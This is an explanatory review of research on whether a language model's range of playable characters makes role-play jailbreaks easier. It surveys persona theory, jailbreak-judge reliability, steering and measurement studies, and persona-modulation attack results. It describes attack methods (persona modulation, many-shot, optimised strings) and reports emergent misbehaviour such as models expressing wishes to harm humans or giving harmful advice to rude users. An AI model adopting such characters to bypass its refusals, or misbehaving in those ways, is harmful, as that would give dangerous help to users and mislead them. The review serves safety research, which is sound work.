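# Does the range of characters a language model can play make it easier to jailbreak?

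## What are a model's characters, and what is a role-play jailbreak?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the opening of a document, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. It can continue a court transcript, a love letter or a villain's monologue, but the companies that sell chatbots train their models to answer by default as one speaker, a helpful and harmless assistant that refuses dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as somebody else or inside a fictional scene. The model then answers some requests that it would have refused as the assistant.

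A model that can play more characters might be easier to jailbreak through role-play, because the attacker has more characters to choose from. If so, developers could make models somewhat safer by training them to play fewer characters, but this would make them less useful for fiction, teaching and games.

### Where the characters come from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a neural network on a vast body of human text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The network learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The trained network is called a base model.

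Although a language model is trained only to predict the next word, it learns to represent characters because people wrote the text, and a good guess about who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their persona and the situation together still predict what they write. (Much of the literature uses "persona" for what we call a character, meaning a speaker with recognisable traits, values and manner that a model can voice.) *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue that story well, a model needs some representation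 of what each of them knows and wants.

A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes doing this by starting with a text that sets the scene like a script, describes the chatbot's part, and includes some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation of the conversation is then what a character fitting that description would write. Today's system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's messages, descends from this method. Researchers often use system prompts to assign a character.

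Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model, unlike an actor, doesn't commit to a single character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start, but a language model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, at any point the model has a range of characters compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows or shifts that range. Because the user writes many of those lines, they can lead the model, on purpose or by accident, into a character its designers never intended. The model draws these characters from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text.

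In the second stage, post-training, developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and "the Assistant". They reinforce helpful, accurate replies and suppress harmful ones. The Assistant becomes the model's default character, and it also learns to decline some requests, which is called refusal.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model is the claim that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, without otherwise changing how the model plays characters. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, credit the idea to earlier work, including that of Shanahan and colleagues. Their paper, *the persona selection model*, formally treats training as an update on evidence. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over characters, including many rival guesses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude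 or manipulative. Each post-training example adds weight to the guesses that predicted the trained reply and takes weight from those that did not. One can then predict the chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. The result of training is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the same theory, concludes that post-training shifts weight towards the Assistant without eliminating the other characters, which is what matters for jailbreaks.

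Much of the support for the persona account comes from models generalising in unexpected ways. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm humans, although the coding tasks had no apparent connection with that. According to the persona account, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The broader change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits the account because complying with a request is not a sign of malice. As looser behavioural evidence, Claude writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Studies of models' internals also find mechanisms shared between the Assistant and characters in text. For example, one internal feature that drives misbehaviour in a badly trained GPT-4o is also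 active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

I would not lean too hard on any of this, and neither do Marks and colleagues.

They point out that current tools may detect reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in the theory's favour. Most of the results also predate the theory, and fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones.

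*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters, each written in reply to a user's request for a story. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. In ordinary chats afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The Assistant picked up traits more often from characters that resembled it. *Story Imprinting* presents this as a possible conflict with the persona selection model, which seems reasonable because writing a story about a saboteur is poor evidence that the writer is one. Traits seem to spread from other characters to the default one more easily than the theory suggests.

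The theory's proponents are mainly unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien agent with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask (the "shoggoth", after a fictional monster). At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine, like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. In between, a simple routing mechanism picks which character to play. Some observations count against the purest version of the engine view, because they show the Assistant's preferences affecting text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task it prefers and one it avoids. It gave 88% probability to the side leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other, while its base model stayed near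 even odds across many variants of the test. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers, also raises the concern that longer and heavier post-training may produce models that behave less like characters.

There is also a dispute over whether the Assistant is one role among equals. The essay *role playing vs self modelling* argues that it is not. A model playing John F. Kennedy will run into coding problems and users that make no sense for Kennedy, whereas a model playing an AI assistant will mostly meet situations that fit the role. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers some experimental support. It reports that post-trained models make their most confident next-token predictions when reading text they wrote as the Assistant, and that base models show no such effect. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise concludes that if a model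 has anything like a self, it is the Assistant. These findings and arguments don't rule out role-play attacks, but they suggest that getting a model to leave the Assistant role takes more than giving it a new name.

### How researchers score a jailbreak

Role-play jailbreaks include persona modulation, in which the attacker assigns the model a character that would be willing to comply. Other attacks need no new character. Many-shot prompting fills a long prompt with examples of a behaviour so that the model continues it, and optimised-text attacks use a computer search to find odd strings that stop the model from refusing.

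The usual measure for all of them is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. If 30 of 200 requests get a harmful answer, the rate is 15%. There are usually thousands of answers to grade, so researchers normally use an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with grading instructions.

The judges' results differ widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. The dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the answers that humans called harmful, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful by the human vote. Three chat-model judges flagged from 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight evaluators scored the same 1,040 responses to an optimised-text attack, and their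 success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Moving the cutoff on one five-point scale lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

The choice of judge can even change which model an attack appears to work better on. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case where a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Small differences between studies that use different judges therefore mean very little. Comparisons within one study deserve more trust when they use a single judge that the researchers have checked against people. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.6% agreement between its judge and a human on 200 samples.

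### Activation directions and steering

Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer of the network produces as a model processes text. An activation direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which some property varies, such as refusal or resemblance to the Assistant.

Suppose a model's state consisted of just two numbers, averaging (5, 3) when it answers as the Assistant and (2, −1) when it answers as other characters. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction from the others towards the Assistant is (0.6, 0.8). A new state of (1, 2) has position 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along this direction, which is between the other characters' average of 0.4 and the Assistant's average of 5.4.

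Steering means shifting the state along the direction while the model runs. Adding two units moves (1, 2) to (2.2, 3.6), whose position along the direction is 4.2, much closer to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues did this at a middle layer for every token, using a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Steering is a useful test because if behaviour changes when researchers shift the state, the direction has some influence on behaviour and is not merely correlated with it.

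### The hypothesis, link by link

The suspicion is that if a model can play more characters, more of them would comply with a harmful request. An attacker could then more easily get the model to speak as one of them, which would raise the attack success rate.

Character range is the number of distinct characters a model can voice when prompted. It includes librarians and knights as well as poisoners, so a wider range doesn't necessarily give an attacker many more usable characters. An attacker also needs only one character that complies with a harmful request, and human fiction supplies many villains. If a model can voice 50 characters and five would comply, going to 500 characters and 50 that comply may add little. It would help the attacker more if developers had trained the model to resist the obvious villains, because a wider range leaves more obscure ones to try. That is probably the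 strongest argument for the hypothesis. The number of characters is also uncertain, because *Where is the Mind?* notes that many playable characters may have no stable profile behind them. A pirate, for example, may be little more than the Assistant speaking in a different style.

A model can have a character in its range without adopting it when prompted. Role susceptibility is how readily a prompt makes a model drop the Assistant's identity and speak wholly as another character, and it can change while the range stays fixed. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, that it was a debugger and asked its name. It answered that it was Qwen, a language model. The debugger was in its range both times, but the model introduced itself as a software developer with over a decade of experience only after they steered it away from the Assistant.

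Refusal may also persist when a model changes character. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening of a dangerous set of instructions outside the chat format, with no message addressed to the Assistant. If some of the tendency to refuse belongs to the network as a whole, a new character will not necessarily remove it.

Characters also differ in how harmful they are. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the Assistant in Qwen's internal states, yet the demon produced more harmful answers. A model can therefore leave its default character completely and adopt a decent one. An evil character also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since it may threaten and boast without giving any usable help, and the judge then has to decide how to score such an answer.

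A jailbreak can also raise the attack success rate without introducing a new character. Marks and colleagues think that optimised strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant. *The persona selection model* describes many-shot prompts as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant itself complies with everything. If these explanations are right, reducing the range of characters a model can play would not obviously weaken either attack.

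## How can the range of characters a model can play be measured?

The simplest way to measure character range is to list many roles, ask the model to play each one, and count how many it can play. Lu and colleagues collected the data for such a count when they built the Assistant Axis. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote a list of 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then classified each response by whether it played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all.

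Lu and colleagues kept any role with at least ten full or ten partial portrayals and treated the two kinds separately, so 275 roles could yield up to 550 entries. Qwen 3 32B yielded 463, Gemma 2 27B 448 and Llama 3.3 70B 377. Llama has the narrowest range by this count, but when they compared the characters within each model, Llama's differed from one another in the most ways and Gemma's in the fewest.

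So a raw count of characters can rank models in the opposite order to a measure of how varied those characters are. A raw count is also easy to inflate. Ten responses out of 1,200 is less than 1%, so a model can get credit for a role it almost never plays. Bard, poet and playwright count as three roles even if the model speaks in the same flowery way for all of them. A consultant, which is close to the Assistant, counts as much as a leviathan, which is far from it.

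### How far a prompt can shift a model

One alternative is to measure how far a prompt shifts the model's behaviour, instead of whether the model accepts a role. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measure this shift, which they call prompt steerability, in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They change the model's behaviour only through the wording of the prompt, without directly editing its internal states.

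Their definition starts from a fixed set of test prompts X. The model M answers each prompt x with some text y, and scoring functions s turn the answer into numbers, such as how agreeable it is. The expected distribution of these scores is the model's evaluation profile:

p = E[ P(s(x, y)) | y ~ M(x), x ∈ X ]

A function σ then rewrites every test prompt, for example by adding a system prompt. Scoring the new answers gives a second profile, p_σ. Prompt steerability is how far the choice of σ can move p_σ from the original profile, p.

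To put numbers on this, Miehling and colleagues used a public set of first-person statements from Anthropic, each of which fits or contradicts one trait. They tested six small open models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits. The system prompt tells the model to abide by k principles, which are statements from one side of a trait. The model then answers yes or no when asked whether it would say various other statements about the same trait. The steerability index for the positive direction is

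γ⁺ = [ W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺) ] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p_k is the profile after k statements, p⁺ is the profile of a model that always answers on the positive side, and p⁻ is the profile of one that always answers on the negative side. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The index for the negative direction swaps p⁺ and p⁻.

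Suppose, for simplicity, that all of a model's probability sits at 0.8 on an agreeableness scale from 0 to 1. A prompt that moves it all to 0.9 scores (0.2 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.1. A prompt that moves it all to 0.3 scores (0.8 − 0.3) / 1 = 0.5. The highest possible score for an upward shift is 0.2, because the model started 0.2 below the top of the scale.

Miehling and colleagues found that steerability is limited, and that all six models moved further down than up on the personality traits. With a single statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.20 upward and 0.66 downward on these traits, and IBM's Granite 7B averaged only 0.07 and 0.19. Moving down doesn't mean becoming nastier, since the traits include psychopathy and narcissism. Some of the asymmetry must come from where the models start, as in the example, and some from resistance to being moved, but the index alone doesn't separate the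 two.

Adding statements usually shifted a model further, and the more capable models levelled off sooner. But Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, sometimes moved back as the list grew. Miehling and colleagues suggest this is because a long list of statements resembles a many-shot jailbreak, so a model with a defence against many-shot prompting may also resist their test. Its low score would then reflect the defence rather than a narrow range, and using that score to explain jailbreak success would be circular.

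The other problem is that the benchmark tests one trait at a time, because each statement is labelled for only one trait. A model that can be warm or cold and outgoing or shy in all four combinations would get the same indices as a model that can only be warm and outgoing or cold and shy, even though the first can play twice as many characters. This probably matters in practice, since earlier work that Miehling and colleagues cite found that models were harder to shift towards characters with statistically unlikely combinations of traits.

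### A map of characters inside the model

Lu and colleagues compared whole characters using the model's internal activations. For each role they kept, they took the responses in which the model played that role and averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the response tokens. This average is a role vector, a single point that represents the character inside the model. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one to leave only the differences between characters.

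The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each line is a principal component, and its variance, λ, measures how much the points spread along it. If a few components account for most of the total variance, the model's characters differ mainly in a few ways.

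Although the analysis used hundreds of role vectors, just 4 components account for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and again found that a few components were enough.

The largest component is nearly the same in all three models. It runs from bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default Assistant is only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role on this component, but well inside the range on the other leading components. Judging by these models' internal states, then, characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant. Later components are less similar across models. The second runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers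 in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

This finding led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of all fully played role vectors)

They compute it separately at each layer. Its cosine similarity with the largest component (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. They recommend this definition over the component itself because another model's largest component might not align with the Assistant.

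The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, not how many characters a model can play. A model could play hundreds of characters that are all close to the Assistant, or just two that are very far from it.

The map can only contain characters from the list, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the list leaves some dimensions out. The map's components account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in the models' activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies. The three models are also well behind the frontier, and each either lacked reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off.

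Lu and colleagues also gave Gemma's base model the responses that the post-trained Gemma had written in character, and recorded its activations. Every role vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the post-trained model, and the three largest components matched at 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They take this as a sign that the distinctions between characters come from pre-training, which seems right. But the base model only processed those responses, and its role vectors would presumably have been much the same whether or not it could have written them itself. Role vectors therefore show which characters a model can distinguish, but they give no evidence of which it can play unless the model wrote the responses.

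### Effective dimension

The number of components needed for 70% of the variance depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio, avoids the cutoff:

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals the number of components when they all have the same variance, and it approaches 1 when a single component dominates.

Two models that can both voice all 275 roles can still have different effective dimensions. For example, both models might have variance in only four components. If the first model's shares of variance are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so its effective dimension is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. If each of the second model's shares is 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25 and its effective dimension is 4. The two models would be equal by a count of roles, although the first one's characters differ mostly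 along one component.

Without the largest component, both models have three equal ones, so both have an effective dimension of 3. If the largest component is resemblance to the Assistant, the first model's characters vary more in how much they resemble the Assistant, but they are no less varied in other ways. It would make sense to calculate the effective dimension with and without the largest component.

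Effective dimension can also differ from the 70% count. Suppose one component holds half the variance and a hundred others hold 0.5% each. It takes 41 components to reach 70%, but the effective dimension is only about 4, because squaring the shares gives the small ones almost no weight. The models' effective dimensions therefore may not come in the same order as their 70% counts, which are 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama.

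In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built activation directions for eight styles of reasoning, such as a planner, a verifier and an explorer, in four open models. Eight fully independent styles would have an effective dimension of 8, but the measured values ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. Some of that overlap may come from the method, because all eight directions were produced with the same prompt template, which may have added a shared component to them. Subtracting the average vector first, as Lu and colleagues did, should remove at least the part that all roles share.

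Noise, by contrast, can inflate the number of components, because random error spreads variance over many of them. A role vector that averages ten responses is less precise than one that averages a thousand. Llama's 19 components could partly reflect this noise. This would be easy to check by splitting each role's responses in half, building a map from each half, and keeping only the components that appear in both.

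Herrmann and colleagues also give a reason not to trust the names of such directions too much. They had another model label each paragraph of reasoning with one of the eight styles, then ranked the styles by how strongly the paragraph's activations pointed towards each. In two of the four models, this ranking matched the labels less well than a fixed order from most to least common style.

### Variety across a simulated population

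Nobody knows what effective dimension a model with a "full" range of characters should have. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people instead. The researchers described 1,144 fictional people by 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models played each of these people while answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, rating 131 moral scenarios and writing short self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 real participants in the United States.

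Each set of questionnaire answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby, where "nearby" means within the distance to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Uniformity compares the gaps between simulated people with their distance from random locations, using the Hopkins statistic. This is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 when they clump together. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the points spread in locally, from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. (On a line, doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat sheet it quadruples it.)

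Xiao and colleagues use all three measures because each can mislead on its own. In one of their illustrations, a single line winding through the space reaches 89% of the human neighbourhoods, so it would score highly on coverage alone. They also apply the effective dimension formula to answers, using 1 / Σp² to count how many of the five answer options a model effectively uses on each item, where p is the share of characters choosing each option.

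| | Coverage | Local dimension | Clumping (Hopkins) | Options used, personality | Options used, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
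| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 | 2.86 |

No model matches the human participants, a failure Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. When they raised the number of characters from 50 to 1,100, the models gained little coverage or complexity. This is more direct evidence against measuring range by counting roles than any thought experiment.

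Surprisingly, training models specifically to play characters reduced their coverage. Further training on characters from literature cut Llama-3.1-8B's coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, gave the middle answer to 84% of personality items. Qwen3-32B's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar training, and to 0.38 in HER-32B, a Qwen3-32B model that also had reinforcement learning for role-play. A model sold for role-play therefore may not have a wide character range.

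The narrowing doesn't appear on every task, though. On the moral scenarios, CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the answer scale than any other model, and more than it had before the character training. Those scenarios have no human comparison, so it is hard to say whether the wider spread is useful variety or noise. All the starting models had already been post-trained, so the comparison can't show how ordinary post-training affects range.

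Noise is a concern with this kind of measure, because a model that answers at random would look very versatile on some of these metrics. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, had the highest local dimension and no clumping on the questionnaire, but it covered only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. In its self-introductions, only 17% of the variation in style came from differences between characters, and the rest appeared between repeated samples of the same character.

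Following the character description doesn't solve the problem either, because every model whose answers closely tracked the assigned traits also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, characters with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, whereas a difference of 2 counts as huge in research on people.

Another drawback of coverage for studying jailbreaks is that it is measured against a sample of ordinary Americans. A demon, a rogue computer or a hive mind would probably fall outside the human region and add nothing to the score, though attackers have good reason to try such characters.

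### How long a character lasts

A model may take on a character at once and lose it a few minutes later. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

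Ratings for knowledge, style and staying in character all fell over the course of the conversations, and they fell faster when the user asked for ordinary help. The models' answers to personality questions became more like those of the same model with no assigned character. A search for words that distinguish in-character replies from default ones found 41% fewer patterns at the end of the conversations than at the start. The conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the decline didn't happen just because the models could no longer read the instructions. Larger models stayed in character better, but they also declined.

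Luz de Araujo and colleagues also asked the models unsafe questions during the conversations. At the start, models in character answered more of these questions than default models did. As the character faded, they refused more of them and approached the default rate. But they also refused more harmless questions than default models at the start, and this got worse as the interview conversations went on.

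Persistence is therefore relevant to safety, but it is a poor measure of range. A model could play only eight characters and sustain each for a hundred rounds, or play thousands and sustain each for only five. Persistence measures how strongly the model tends to return to the Assistant character, which is closer to role susceptibility. The two still differ, because an attacker may need only one harmful answer, and a character that has faded by round 50 can still give that answer in round 1.

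Lu and colleagues tested role susceptibility more directly. They picked 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher and lawyer, because models usually accept these while still identifying as an AI. They asked questions like "Who are you?" and had a judge decide whether the Assistant or another speaker was answering.

### Which measure fits the hypothesis

All of these measures start from prompts, so a result may depend on the wording as well as the model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one attribute in a character description, such as tolerance for risk, shifts a model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, where each pair was one model before and after further training. For each attribute, they fitted multipliers that describe how training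 strengthens or weakens its effect. When they reworded the prompts for six of the pairs, multipliers refitted to the new wording predicted the model's answers better in all six than the old multipliers with a single overall adjustment. When they changed only the examples in the prompt, refitting often gave no such improvement.

A range score from a single prompt template is hard to trust because the wording of the prompt affects the score. Lu and colleagues used five system prompts per role, which should average out some of this effect, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all of them from one set of instructions.

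With that caution, the effective dimension of the role vectors probably fits the hypothesis best. Extra characters help an attacker only if they differ from one another. An attacker who has failed with a pirate character gains little from trying a second pirate. Adding a near-duplicate barely changes the effective dimension, but it raises a raw count by one. Effective dimension also covers whole characters, unlike the steerability indices, and can include inhuman ones, which coverage mostly leaves out.

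To measure range separately from role susceptibility, the calculation should use only full portrayals. The published figures of 4, 8 and 19 include partial ones, in which the model still identifies as an AI and so is still playing the Assistant. The calculation should also use the same roles, prompts and questions for every model, and the same number of responses to compute each vector. Otherwise, a difference between models could be due only to a difference in noise.

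Effective dimension describes only the overall spread of characters, so it can miss changes that matter for security. If training adds a single malicious character unlike any of the other 275, the effective dimension will hardly change, even though the model may have become much easier to jailbreak. Researchers would have to measure separately how many of the distinct characters give harmful answers.

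The calculation also requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models. For those models, the same formula could work on behaviour instead of activations. Researchers could ask each character a fixed set of questions, average several answers per question to reduce noise, and compute the variance shares from the scores. Xiao and colleagues' questionnaire data already have roughly this form, but their 1,144 characters are all ordinary people, so researchers would need to add some villains.

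## How much does an assigned character change the success of an attack?

Choosing between characters helps an attacker only if some of them get more harmful answers than others. Researchers can test this by changing the character while keeping the model and the harmful requests fixed. An early experiment of this kind used characters picked for their willingness to comply.

### Characters picked because they would comply

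Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, tested persona modulation on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, all among the leading chat models of the time. They listed 43 categories of harm that providers forbid and had GPT-4 write one request for each, plus five characters who would comply with it. With three prompts per character and three answers per prompt, each model gave 45 answers per category, or 1,935 in total. For comparison, each model also answered every request 20 times with no character.

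| Model | Harmful answers with no character | Harmful answers with an assigned character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

(One passage of the paper swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its abstract agrees with the ones here.)

The increase is large for all three models, but the paper's headline figure of a 185-fold rise for GPT-4 is unreliable because the baseline rate of 0.23% represents only two harmful answers out of 860. One more would have cut the ratio by a third.

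GPT-4 also judged whether the answers were harmful. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that 91% of those GPT-4 flagged were harmful, but that it missed about a third of the harmful ones. If the same error rates hold for GPT-4's answers in character, its true rate of harmful answers was closer to 60% than to the measured 42%.

A bigger problem is that the judge was asked whether an answer contained harmful content of the relevant kind, not whether it gave anyone usable help. Some of the requests were also innocuous, such as a question about the roles of men and women in society. A default model can answer that without refusing or saying anything harmful, while a sexist character will give a sexist answer. In such cases the harmful content comes from the character, and there was no refusal to overcome. Categories of this type had some of the highest rates across the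 three models: 96% for xenophobia, 83% for disinformation campaigns and 81% for sexism.

The method also worked on requests for dangerous instructions, but needed more human effort. When a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to almost all the requests, including ones about making drugs and bombs. Each attack took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for an attack written entirely by hand.

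The same collection of prompts still works on later open models. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a character and a question from it and tested them on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone.

Neither result shows why the characters work. A character willing to do harm is a different speaker from the Assistant and also has bad values. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers need to assign characters with no inclination to do harm.

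### Ordinary characters added to a fixed attack

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned a model characters based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. Each of their five system prompts describes a person high in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. They prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests with no character assigned, then sent them unchanged to the model under each system prompt.

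The study tested seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters against three published attacks. PAIR uses another model to reword the request, LAA optimises a string of text, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks that people wrote. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority vote of three human experts on 92 of 100 answers.

Without an attack, none of the models gave a single harmful answer under any of the six conditions, so none of these characters was a jailbreak by itself. With an attack, the character sometimes made a dramatic difference. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

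| Model and attack | No character | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 8 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

No trait raised the success rate in every case. The agreeable character cut AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%, but more than doubled it against Mistral-7B. Against Llama-2-7B, the conscientious character raised LAA's success rate from 2% to 58% but made no difference to AutoDAN's.

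Park and colleagues emphasise that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one character gave a higher success rate than no character. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the system prompts only moved the rate up and down at random, one of the five characters would have the highest of the six rates five times out of six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations.

Across all 21 combinations, the published attack success rates average 37.8% with no character and 38.2% with one. Ordinary characters made the attacks much less predictable but barely raised their average success rate.

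Roles that people actually use also have unpredictable effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection and tested them with the LAA attack on two sizes of Llama 2. On the 13B model, success rates ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor, compared with 14% for no role. On the 7B model, they ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach, compared with 2% for no role.

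The riskiest roles differed between the two models. With the data analyst role, for example, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on the 7B model and 12% of the time on the 13B model. Across all 15 roles, the rank correlation between the two models was roughly zero, where 1 means the roles fall in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. This is surprising because the models come from the same family and faced the same attack.

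All 15 roles and all five personalities raised LAA's success against Llama-2-7B. Almost any system prompt might disrupt whatever makes the attack fail on that model, in which case the character itself would matter little. The experiment did not include a neutral system prompt of similar length, which would have tested this.

The jump from 2% to 58% also depends on the requests. On a larger set of 520 requests from the same benchmark, the conscientious character raised success similarly, from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other benchmarks, LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B, with or without a character. A cruder judge scored those two benchmarks, but its usual mistake was to label harmless answers harmful, so it probably doesn't explain the zeros.

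Sampling settings also matter. In the main experiment, the models always output the most likely next token. When Park and colleagues sampled more randomly from Llama-2-7B, LAA's success rate with no character rose from 2% to 20%, and the gaps between characters narrowed. For AutoDAN, the gaps widened.

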